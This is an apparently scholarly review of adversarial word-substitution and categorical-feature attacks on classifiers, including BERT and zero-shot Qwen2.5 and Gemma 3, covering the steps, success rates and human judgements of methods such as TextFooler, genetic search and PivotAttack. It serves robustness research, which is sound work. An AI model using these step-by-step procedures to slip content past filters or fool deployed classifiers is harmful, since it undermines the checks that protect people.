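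1. Compute the gradient of the wrong label's probability with respect to each word's embedding, and score each word by the length of that gradient vector.
2. Take the five words with the highest scores.
3. Build every combination of their candidates, including combinations that leave some of the five unchanged.
4. Run the model on all of them and keep the one with the highest probability for the wrong label.

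The attack therefore uses the gradient only to choose where to search, and chooses the change itself using the model's actual output. It is inspired by the Gauss-Southwell rule in optimisation, which adjusts the coordinate with the largest gradient and provably beats choosing coordinates at random. But a long gradient vector shows only that the word's position matters, and the word may have no candidate replacement that moves its embedding in a useful direction. HotFlip avoids this problem by scoring each replacement as well as each position.

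Step 3 can take a lot of computation. With 15 candidates for each of five words, plus the option of keeping the original, there are 16⁵ combinations, or just over a million. Lei and colleagues set 15 as the maximum and also filtered candidates for similarity and fluency, so most words presumably had far fewer.

The paper compares three searches on a convolutional network. All three use the same candidate words and can change up to 20% of the words in a text. The gradient-only search picks synonyms using a first-order estimate. The one-word search picks each change by running the model on the candidates. The table gives attack success rates, with running times in brackets. The paper does not give a unit for the times.

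| Task | Gradient only | One word per round | Up to five words per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or real news | 12.8% (0.21) | 28.4% (1.46) | 45.4% (0.31) |
| Spam or ordinary email | 3.4% (0.05) | 24.9% (0.33) | 45.3% (0.09) |
| Positive or negative Yelp review | 9.1% (0.03) | 45.0% (0.21) | 55.9% (0.05) |

The gradient-only search did badly on all three tasks, which fits the weakness of first-order estimates for large jumps. The five-word search beat the one-word search everywhere and took about a quarter of the time. On news, it succeeded 39.7% of the time with a budget of 5%. The one-word search succeeded 26.2% of the time with the same budget and only 28.4% with a budget of 20%.

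The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the gradient, because the two searches differ both in how they choose words and in how many they change together. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but Lei and colleagues left it on at 5% during the attacks, so the model's output varied from run to run. They note that this noise can hide the gain from a single word, while the gain from five is easier to detect. The one-word search might well have done better against a model without dropout.

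Their full attack begins by paraphrasing whole sentences. This step is also greedy, but it doesn't use the gradient, because a paraphrase can change the number of words and shift every position after it. On Yelp reviews, changing 10% of the words flipped about 5% of predictions, but almost 60% when up to 60% of the sentences were paraphrased first. In one news story about a police chase, the attack changed "Man" to "Guy" in the headline and "drive-thru" to "drive-through", and reworded a few phrases. The recurrent network's prediction went from fake with 100% confidence to real with 77% confidence. Across the news test set, the full attack cut that network's accuracy from 93.3% to 16.5%.

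### Finding the important features without a gradient

The masking search in Yang and colleagues' *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* ranks the features only once, by how much masking each one hurts the prediction, and selects the top *k* together. For each of these in turn, it then tries every word in a fixed dictionary and keeps the best.

Changing *k* words in a text of *d* words, with a dictionary of *D* words, takes *d* + *kD* runs of the model. The film reviews in the tests averaged 326 words and the dictionary held 500, so changing five words takes about 2,800 runs. The attack works on black-box models as long as they reveal probabilities. Because it ranks positions only once, it doesn't account for one change making another position more important.

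Changing five characters reduced a character-based news classifier's accuracy from 90% to the level of random guessing, which is 25% with four classes. But the replacements were only loosely restricted. Replacement words came from the 500 most frequent words, and no replacement had to resemble the original.

The second method in the paper, the Gumbel Attack, trains a neural network in advance to predict which features to change and what to replace them with. It needs far fewer runs for each new text, but it succeeds less often.

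### Records made of categories

All of this also applies to features other than words. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, attacked two kinds of categorical record. The first was a log of 20 steps in a computer intrusion, where each step was one of 1,103 malicious actions. A recurrent network used the log to predict what would come next. The second was a patient's history of up to 200 medical visits, with 4,130 possible diagnosis codes, which a network used to predict heart failure. The attacker could replace an action in the log, or add or remove a diagnosis in the patient's history.

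They replaced strict submodularity with a sliding scale. The submodularity ratio γ compares the separate gains from a group of changes with the group's joint gain, in the worst case over all groups *A* up to a given size and all starting sets *S*:

$$\gamma = \min_{S,\,A} \; \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \left[f(S \cup \{a\}) - f(S)\right]}{f(S \cup A) - f(S)}$$

Greedy search then achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−γ) of the best gain, which is 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 0.5. In the "pretty good" example, the separate gains are zero, so γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

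Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound on γ for classifiers whose gradients can't change too quickly, including ordinary recurrent networks. The bound falls towards zero when the gradient is very small, so it guarantees little in those cases.

Their baseline is a greedy search that, in each round, tries every remaining change together with every subset of the changes already made. This lets it drop earlier changes that no longer help, but the number of subsets doubles with each round. Their own attack reduces the computation by adapting orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method that builds an approximation by repeatedly adding the component that best matches the part not yet approximated. For each subset of earlier changes, the attack computes a new gradient, shortlists the two to ten changes with the largest gradient entries, and runs the model on only those. It then adds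 the best change found.

The thorough search flipped every prediction on both datasets with one change per record. The version guided by matching pursuit succeeded on 98% of records but needed between 1.5 and 2.1 changes on average, depending on the data and the length of the shortlist. So the gradient-based shortlist often missed a single change that would have flipped the prediction, much as HotFlip did. With a randomly chosen shortlist, the attack succeeded on only 10% to 25% of the medical records within the one-minute limit.

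When one change is enough, thorough greedy search always finds it, because it tries every possible single change. We can therefore learn little from these results about whether greedy search handles combinations well.

Wang and colleagues tested the theory more directly by forcing a network's weights to be positive, which makes the attack problem submodular. Their guided search then needed only 1.01 changes per intrusion log, as the theory predicts. But the constraint also lowered the classifier's accuracy on the logs from 96.0% to 88.7%, and a worse classifier may be easier to fool for other reasons. The results on medical records are better evidence for the theory, because accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 93.0% while the number of changes needed still dropped from about 1.9 to 1.5.

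They also ran the five-word attack by Lei and colleagues under the name GradAttack. It succeeded on nearly all records but made more changes than necessary. On the medical records it averaged 3.1 changes when it considered two features per round and 6.4 when it considered ten. Testing combinations finds pairs that work together, but the best combination in a round can easily include changes that weren't needed to flip the prediction.

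### Treating features as slot machines

The doubling in each round makes matching pursuit slow on larger budgets. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) avoids this doubling with an attack called FEAT, which treats the choice of features as a multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better.

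FEAT uses the gradient to shortlist influential features and tests the values of each one. It then repeatedly changes the feature with the highest "upper confidence" score, which is the feature's average reward plus a bonus if FEAT has rarely tried it or its rewards vary. The reward is the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong label outscores the correct one. After a number of changes equal to a third of the budget, FEAT computes a new gradient and a new shortlist. The computation grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

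Bao and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per attack. The table shows success rates and the average number of times each attack evaluated the classifier.

| Data (most changes allowed) | Thorough greedy search | Matching pursuit | FEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (6) | 97%, 24,000 | 96%, 7,000 | 97%, 887 |
| Intrusion logs (5) | 80%, 37,000 | 77%, 127 | 92%, 111 |
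| Windows programs (14) | 88%, 213,256 | 80%, 27,758 | 91%, 5,923 |
| Medical records (6) | 84%, 58,000 | 94%, 35 | 94%, 20 |

GradAttack managed 94% on the medical records but only 59% to 78% elsewhere, probably because its unnecessary changes used up the budget.

FEAT beats the thorough search on three of the four datasets, which suggests that greedy search falls well short of the best attack, though the time limit may explain part of FEAT's lead. The thorough search averaged 435 seconds on the Windows programs and 482 on the medical records, so it probably ran out of time on many of them. It averaged only 136 seconds on the intrusion logs, so the time limit is less likely to explain FEAT's 12-point lead there.

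FEAT's theory is weaker than its results. Bao and colleagues prove a limit on regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the single best feature. But an attacker needs a good combination of features, which low regret doesn't guarantee. The proof also assumes that each feature's rewards stay stable, although every change to the input can alter them. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the observation that rewards change little within a few rounds.

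### Greedy search against every combination

The most useful measurements come from *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (2023), in which Xu, He and colleagues set out to replace greedy search. They argue that greedy search considers too few combinations and so finds weak adversarial examples, while trying every combination takes too long.

Their alternative gives each feature a probability distribution over its categories. A housing type can't be 98% "owner", but "owner" can have a 98% chance of being drawn, and a gradient can adjust that chance smoothly. The attack uses gradient ascent to raise the expected loss, with a penalty when the distributions move too far from the original input. To pass the gradient through the sampling step, it uses a smooth approximation to a random draw, as the Gumbel Attack does. The attacker then draws 100 complete inputs,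 all made of real categories, and succeeds if any of them flips the prediction within the budget. Xu and colleagues repeat this for several penalty strengths.

They compared it with four searches that first choose the features and then fill in the replacements. One chooses features by running the model and fills them in greedily, which is essentially the method of Yang and colleagues. Another chooses features by gradient and tries every combination of replacements, which is essentially a round of the attack by Lei and colleagues. The table shows success rates and average times for a character-based news classifier and a classifier of gene fragments, with four changes allowed.

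| Features chosen by | Replacements found by | News | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Every combination | 83.1%, 19,160 s | 90.1%, 2.7 s |
| Running the model | Greedy search | 74.5%, 15.7 s | 80.6%, 0.92 s |
| Gradient | Every combination | 79.2%, 7,551 s | 77.1%, 0.92 s |
| Gradient | Greedy search | 67.5%, 0.61 s | 74.8%, 0.04 s |
| Probabilistic attack | Probabilistic attack | 84.7%, 17.8 s | 90.3%, 2.6 s |

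The first two rows differ only in whether the search is greedy. At every budget from two to five where the exhaustive search finished, greedy search's success rate was 5 to 10 percentage points lower, or 87% to 94% of the exhaustive rate. On the news items, it took 16 seconds instead of more than five hours. The loss is small for the time saved, but a tester who relied on greedy search would wrongly call some inputs safe.

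Choosing features by gradient often reduced attack success more than filling in their values greedily. It lowered the success rate of greedy search by 3 to 25 points compared with choosing features by running the model. The largest drop was for attacks that made a single change to an intrusion log. With only one change, there are no combinations to miss, so the only possible error is picking the wrong feature.

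Even the exhaustive searches in the table fall short of the best attack, because they choose which features to change before trying any replacements. With one change allowed on the news items, the exhaustive search succeeded 41.2% of the time and the probabilistic attack 46.3%. Xu and colleagues' objection is therefore fair, but the improvement over the better greedy search was at most about 10 percentage points. The gradient-guided greedy search was also 29 times faster than the probabilistic attack on news, which matters when attacking thousands of inputs.

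An attack's success can depend more on the model it targets than on its search method. Three of these studies attacked recurrent networks trained on the same kind of intrusion log. Wang and colleagues flipped every prediction with one change, Xu and colleagues flipped about two-thirds with one change, and Bao and colleagues' thorough search flipped 80% with up to five. But each group trained its own network, and Bao and colleagues used a different activation function and added dropout, so success rates from different papers are a poor guide to which attack is stronger. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which introduces a common benchmark for attacks on tables, still calls the area "relatively underexplored".

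All these attacks also measure the size of a change by counting the features changed, which treats trivial and drastic swaps alike. In *Non-Uniform Adversarial Perturbations for Discrete Tabular Datasets*, Nandy, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) instead measure distance with learned embeddings of the categories and let some features matter more than others. Their Discrete Non-uniform Approximation attack turns the problem of choosing a set of features into a continuous one and solves it approximately with gradient descent. They tested it on two large e-commerce datasets in which nearly all records belong to one class.

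## Replacement words that keep the meaning, 2018 to 2026

An edit budget counts trivial and drastic swaps equally, so attacks on text also limit which words can replace each word, usually to those close in meaning. Since 2018, many attacks have taken replacements from the same set of word embeddings, which researchers adjusted in 2016 to separate synonyms from opposites. Papers reported success rates above 90% for these attacks, but readers often disagreed that the altered texts kept their original meaning.

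### Synonyms and opposites

An attacker can find candidate replacements for a word by taking the words whose embeddings are nearest to its own by cosine similarity. Ordinary embeddings are badly suited to this because training places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, and people use opposites such as "expensive" and "inexpensive" in nearly identical sentences.

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". The nearest neighbour of "east" was "west".

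Their remedy, counter-fitting, moves the embeddings after training, using lists of 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms. Let *d* be the distance between two words before the move and *d*′ the distance after it, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Counter-fitting minimises the sum of three penalties:

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\ 1-d') \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d' \;+\; \sum_{\text{old neighbours}} \max(0,\ d'-d)$$

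The antonym penalty pushes antonyms apart until their embeddings are at right angles, and the synonym penalty pulls synonyms together. The last penalty keeps words that were originally close neighbours from drifting apart, which preserves what the embeddings had captured from ordinary text. The procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

Afterwards the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Mrkšić and colleagues checked the embeddings against SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning. The rank correlation with people's judgements rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, which already drew on a database of paraphrases. Individual annotators average 0.78 on the same measure. Some pairs still ranked far too high, including "groom" with "bride" and "dinner" with "breakfast".

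Attackers add filters to remove unsuitable replacements. One requires the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, which rules out the neighbour "afford", a verb that would give "an afford hotel". Another uses a language model to estimate how probable each candidate is between the words on either side, and drops the improbable ones. A third uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one list of numbers, and requires the lists for the original and altered sentences to have a high cosine similarity. The HotFlip test on film reviews, which succeeded on about 2% of sentences, already used a part-of-speech check and a minimum word similarity.

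### Two spaces that disagree

A gradient attack on text can use two sets of embeddings. The victim model's own embeddings are used to compute the gradient, which indicates how a swap will affect the prediction. A separate set, such as the counter-fitted embeddings, determines which words count as synonyms. Using the victim's embeddings for both would be risky, because if "good" and "bad" are close together in them, the attack would accept one as a synonym for the other.

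The most useful swaps for an attacker are small in the similarity space and large in the victim's. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, turn this into a formula. They approximate rewordings of a text by small continuous changes *u*. Each change moves the text by a squared distance of *u*ᵀ*Bu* in the similarity space and *u*ᵀ*Au* in the victim's, where *A* and *B* are matrices computed from the two models' derivatives. An attacker who may move the text by at most η in the similarity space can then move it in the victim's space by at most

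$$\eta\sqrt{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^{\top}Au}{u^{\top}Bu}$$

Suppose a rewording moves the text by 0.1 in the similarity space and 0.5 in the victim's. The ratio of the squares is 25. If no other direction has a higher ratio, an attacker limited to a movement of 0.2 in the similarity space can move the victim's representation by at most 0.2 × √25 = 1. That may not flip the prediction, because the movement has to be towards the boundary between the two labels. If a change moves the victim's representation without moving the text in the similarity space, the ratio has no upper limit.

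The formula holds only for small changes, and a word swap is a discrete jump. It still shows that a similarity limit is only as reliable as the model that measures similarity.

### Breeding film reviews

The genetic attack, which Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, introduced, uses no gradient. It needs only the probabilities that the victim model returns. It works on a population of 60 altered copies of the text, and relies on a routine that changes one word:

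1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Take its eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted version of GloVe, and drop any further away than 0.5.
3. Keep the four that a language model rates as most probable in that position.
4. Run the victim model on each, and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

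The attack applies this routine to the original text 60 times to get a starting population of altered copies. The search ends if the best copy fools the model. Otherwise, the attack keeps that copy unchanged and replaces the other 59 with children. For each child, it draws two parents, favouring those closest to the wrong label, takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and applies the one-word routine to the result. This continues for up to 20 generations.

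Combining parents helps with the main weakness of greedy search, which is that it can miss two word swaps that work only together. Each swap can arise in a different copy of the text, and a child of those copies can inherit both.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked 1,000 film reviews that a recurrent network had labelled correctly. They cut long reviews to 100 words and let the attack change up to 20% of the words. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. The network relabelled one negative review as positive after the attack changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting", "kids" to "youngsters", and a few other words in similar ways. Repeating the one-word routine alone, which is a kind of greedy search, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words. But that version picks its words at random, so it is a weak example of greedy search.

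The attack did less well on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It could change only the second sentence, which averaged nine words, and succeeded 70% of the time.

Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small, although 2.23 is close to the middle of the scale.

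As the paper describes it, the routine measures distance from the current word rather than the original, so a word that changes twice could end up further from the original than the 0.5 limit. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that reimplements many text attacks, adds a rule against changing the same word twice.

### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, went back to greedy search, but chose the words carefully. Their attack, TextFooler, also needs the victim's probabilities and no gradient:

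1. Delete each word in turn, run the model, and score the word by how far the correct label's probability falls. If the deletion flips the prediction, add the rise in the new label's probability.
2. Sort the words by score and remove stop words.
3. For the top word, collect up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the counter-fitted space, and keep those that are the same part of speech.
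4. Put each one into the text, discard those that bring the sentence encoder's similarity below a set threshold, and run the model on the rest.
5. If any of them flips the prediction, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop.
6. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, and repeat from step 3 with the next word on the list.

Like the masking search by Yang and colleagues, TextFooler ranks the words only once, which reduces the number of times it has to run the model. Attacking a 20-word sentence from a film review took 166 runs of BERT, and attacking a full review of 215 words took 1,134. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, which researchers fine-tune for tasks such as classifying reviews.

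TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on the single-sentence reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% on news topics, and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, a standard entailment dataset. The ranking was essential, since BERT still got 68.3% of the review sentences right when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random.

The sentence-similarity filter mattered much less. Removing it lowered accuracy on the review sentences from 11.5% to 6.2%, so the filter had blocked few attacks. It did improve some word choices. In a review comparing a film to "a south of the border melrose place", the attack replaced "place" with "spot" when the filter was on and with "mise" when it was off. Even "spot" loses the reference to the television series *Melrose Place*.

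In a human check of 100 review sentences and 100 entailment examples, two judges gave the altered text the same label as the original 92% of the time for reviews and 85% for entailment. They rated grammar at 4.01 out of 5 for altered reviews and 4.22 for the originals. Jin and colleagues also list typical errors, such as changing "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money", because "testify" is a synonym of "show" in a different sense. Changing "kid" to "girl" keeps most of the meaning but can alter the correct answer in an entailment task, since a running kid may not be a girl.

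TextFooler seemed to be a stronger search than the genetic attack. Against a recurrent network on film reviews, it succeeded 99.7% of the time and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded 97.0% of the time and changed 14.7%. On SNLI, their success rates were 95.8% and 70.0%.

### Ranking words by gradient

Running the model once for every word takes a long time on long texts. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, needed an attack fast enough to use while training a model. Their attack, A2T, scores each word by the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to its embedding *e*ᵢ in the victim model:

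$$I(x_i) = \left\| \nabla_{e_i} L \right\|_1$$

A2T ranks words by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When BERT splits a word into pieces, A2T takes the average over the pieces. Ranking all the words in a text takes one forward and one backward pass.

The candidates still come from the counter-fitted space, so A2T uses both kinds of embedding. It computes every word's nearest neighbours in advance, checks the part of speech, and measures sentence similarity with a model that uses a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's encoder. For 1,000 film reviews, ranking words by gradient instead of by TextFooler's method cut the running time from 17,268 seconds to 8,760, and the complete A2T attack took 5,988 seconds.

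Like the five-word attack by Lei and colleagues, A2T ranks words by the size of the gradient and ignores its direction. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) names this as the drawback of gradient ranking. It also cites a 2020 comparison in which gradient ranking performed about as well as the alternatives with less computation. Xu and colleagues, however, found that gradient ranking made greedy search less successful.

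Yoo and Qi also tried taking candidates from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Its replacements can fit the sentence but tend to change its meaning, because "good" and "bad" both fit "this was a … movie". Searching for counter-fitted neighbours ignores the sentence, so it can return a synonym for the wrong sense of the word.

Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's fairly low success rates to strict constraints. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) later tested A2T in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. It reduced BERT's accuracy on review sentences from 84.2% to 59.8%, a much smaller drop than TextFooler's, but needed only about 18 runs of the model per text.

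### Asking readers whether the meaning survived

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether TextFooler and the genetic attack met the standards they had set themselves. They divide realism constraints on text into four kinds, and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?":

- **Semantics:** the meaning must stay the same, which rules out "a winter's day".
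- **Grammaticality:** the change must not add errors, which rules out "Shall I compares thee".
- **Overlap:** the text must stay similar character by character, which rules out "5umm3r's".
- **Non-suspicion:** the text must not look altered, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee".

An attack may need to meet only some of these requirements. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar. Someone distributing a pirated document may not care whether it looks altered, because the readers know it is and want it anyway. Keeping the meaning also doesn't always keep the label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer.

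Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts together and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They set the passing mark at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

Those two averages aren't directly comparable. The TextFooler texts came from attacks on BERT using three sets of reviews, while the genetic attack's texts came from attacks on a recurrent network using one. TextFooler scored 3.41 on the set they share, which consists of long film reviews. Both attacks still fall short of 4. One TextFooler example changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

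A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people seldom make. Across 3,115 examples, mistakes like "a grates, lanky flick", with "a" before a plural, rose from 20 to 294. People shown a mixture of real and altered review sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

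These results are much worse than those from the attacks' original studies, partly because the human judges were asked different questions. Alzantot's volunteers mostly judged whether a review was still negative, and a review can stay negative while many of its details change.

### Tighter limits

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to find similarity thresholds at which people agree that the meaning is intact. They applied these thresholds in TFAdjusted, which uses the same search as TextFooler but requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement, and at least 0.98 between the original and altered texts. TFAdjusted also rejects any swap that adds a grammatical error.

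The altered texts' ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three sets of reviews, and people's ability to spot altered sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. But far fewer attacks succeeded. The table gives success rates against BERT, including those for versions of TFAdjusted with one of the limits removed.

| Data | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | No word limit | No sentence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
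| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on every dataset. The limit on single words caused most of the drop, while removing the grammar check raised success by less than two points. On long film reviews, the sentence limit alone stopped almost no attacks, probably because one odd word among two hundred barely changes the encoder's summary of the whole text.

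The size of the fall is slightly uncertain. Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's original word-similarity threshold as 0.5, but Jin and colleagues report 0.7, so the baseline may have been looser than the attack in the 2019 paper.

Some of the surviving examples are convincing. Changing "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films…" flipped BERT's prediction, even though the plural doesn't change the reviewer's opinion.

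Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" when those attacks have to keep meaning and grammar. This conclusion applies only to current attacks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that a failed search rules out only the candidates it tried. In their continuous model, the number of random candidates needed to cover every nearby rewording grows exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the text can vary.

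High thresholds also exclude good synonyms. Even the best counter-fitted embeddings have a rank correlation of only 0.74 with people's judgements, so many pairs that a reader would accept must fall below 0.9. A person choosing synonyms by hand could use these pairs, so TFAdjusted's success rates are better read as a minimum for what a careful attacker could achieve than as an estimate.

### Greedy and genetic search on equal terms

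The comparison that had favoured TextFooler changed both the search and the constraints. TextFooler's greedy search had a longer list of candidates and looser limits on similarity. To isolate the effect of the search, Morris and colleagues ran the two searches under the same constraints, attacking BERT on 1,000 film-review sentences.

| Constraints | Greedy: success | Greedy: model runs | Genetic: success | Genetic: model runs |
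|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 77 | 95.0% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | 10.6% | 27 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

Genetic search found more attacks than TextFooler under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent lead had come from its looser constraints. The 3.9-point gap with the looser constraints is more convincing than the 1.4-point gap with TFAdjusted's constraints, which could be chance in a sample of 1,000.

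Greedy search still looks good here, finding 96% as many successful attacks as genetic search under loose constraints and 88% as many under strict ones, with between 42 and 164 times fewer runs of the model. Xu and colleagues found a similarly small loss comparing greedy with exhaustive search. The success rate varied by at most four percentage points between search methods but by more than 80 between sets of constraints.

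### Same meaning or same label

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT, then calculated how often whole texts would keep their meaning. They found that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning, and concluded that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data. Adding an extra processing step to the defence cut the attacks' success rates to below 5%.

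Figures this high are easier to understand if one bad swap is enough to change a text's meaning. If each swap independently had a 50% chance of keeping the meaning, a text with five swaps would keep its meaning only about 3% of the time.

In the 2023 study by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, readers still identified the correct sentiment of most texts altered by greedy attacks. This doesn't contradict Hauser and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item changes its meaning but not its topic, so a classifier that then switches its label from "World" to "Sport" has made a mistake. The altered item is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition.

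The right standard depends on the purpose of the attack. If the aim is to test whether a sentiment classifier can recognise a negative review, the altered review only has to remain negative. Someone trying to get a particular message past a filter has to preserve the message, but perhaps not the grammar. Singh and colleagues argue that when testing systems for finance, law or medicine, it may be worth using the strongest attack "even if perturbations are unrealistic".

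That argument is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't justify treating the success rate as a measure of risk. It also doesn't help when the correct label changes, even if the attacker tolerates awkward text.

### An evolutionary attack with fewer limits

Attacks from 2026 still use near-synonyms, but they vary in how strictly they check the result. GAversary, a genetic attack by Singh and colleagues, hides a word and uses up to four words on either side to find the counter-fitted embeddings that best fit the gap. It then keeps the replacement that pushes the victim model furthest towards the wrong label. It does not check part of speech or require a minimum similarity.

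GAversary cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 84.2% to 19.5%. A2T cut it to 59.8%, and BAE, an attack that takes replacements from a masked language model, cut it to 36.5%. All three attacks reduced accuracy less on news topics, where BERT was still 73.2% accurate after GAversary.

GAversary changed 20.7% of the words in the review sentences, compared with 12.0% for A2T and 13.7% for BAE. As with TextFooler in 2019, the attacks being compared differ in both search and constraints, so the comparison can't establish that genetic search caused the improvement. Despite the extra changes, the automatic similarity score was only slightly lower for GAversary (0.84) than for A2T (0.87).

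The examples are mixed. "Final frontier" became "ultimate frontier", which works well. But "some of the figures from the real-life story" became "some of the numerals", and "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" became "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece". Singh and colleagues judged such examples themselves, without asking other readers to rate them. They tested BERT and two smaller kinds of network, but no large language models.

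### PivotAttack

Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, attack models that return only a label, with no probabilities. Deleting a word then usually reveals nothing, because the label stays the same. Their attack instead looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that holds the prediction in place. For a set of words *S*, it estimates

$$p_S = \text{the chance that the label stays the same when only the words in } S \text{ are safe from change}$$

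The attack starts with an empty set and greedily adds the word that raises *p*_S most, until the estimate passes a threshold. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great" and then adds "character". Each estimate requires many runs of the model on randomly altered texts, so the attack treats the choice between candidate sets as a multi-armed bandit problem and spends most of its runs on the top candidates that are hardest to tell apart. FEAT used a related idea for categorical records.

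PivotAttack replaces pivot words with their nearest neighbours in counter-fitted word embeddings. It chooses the version with the highest sentence similarity to the original and limits the share of words it may change. Choosing the most similar version is weaker than requiring a minimum similarity, because even the most similar version may not be close to the original.

The table gives success rates when the attack could run the victim model at most 100 times per text. "Zero-shot" means the language model classified the text from instructions alone, without training for that task.

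| Victim model | Yelp reviews | Yahoo questions | Film-review sentences | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% | 39.7% | 47.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 46.2% | 32.1% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1% | 93.5% | 44.1% | 21.8% |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% |

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 halved the attack's success on Yahoo questions and cut it by about three-quarters on Yelp. Much of the weakness in the zero-shot results may therefore come from using a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on a task it had not been trained for. PivotAttack usually beat its seven rivals, but often narrowly. Its pivot sets explain only part of its success, since choosing pivot words at random lowered success against a recurrent network only from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on the film sentences.

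The method can change a text's true label, because the words a prediction depends on are often the words that make it correct. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the pivot set is "hard" and "resist". Liang and colleagues present this as a success, writing that changing those words "destroys the positive sentiment". If so, a model that switches to "negative" is correct. Ten participants in their study judged which attack picked the more reasonable words, but the study did not test whether the altered texts kept their labels.

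### SEP-Attack and ten attempts

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, go further and build the altered texts without running the victim model at all, by attacking four substitute models together. The attack has four stages:

1. Choose four varied sets of weights for the substitute models, so that different attacks concentrate on different models.
2. Rank the words by deletion, then replace them in order with the synonyms that most reduce the substitutes' weighted confidence. Continue past the edit budget, up to a distance of 0.20 from the original.
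3. Put original words back, starting with those whose loss weakens the attack least, until the distance is down to 0.15. Repeat this and the previous stage ten times for each set of weights.
4. Pick ten of the resulting texts, preferring those that still work when a few of their words change again, and try them on the victim.

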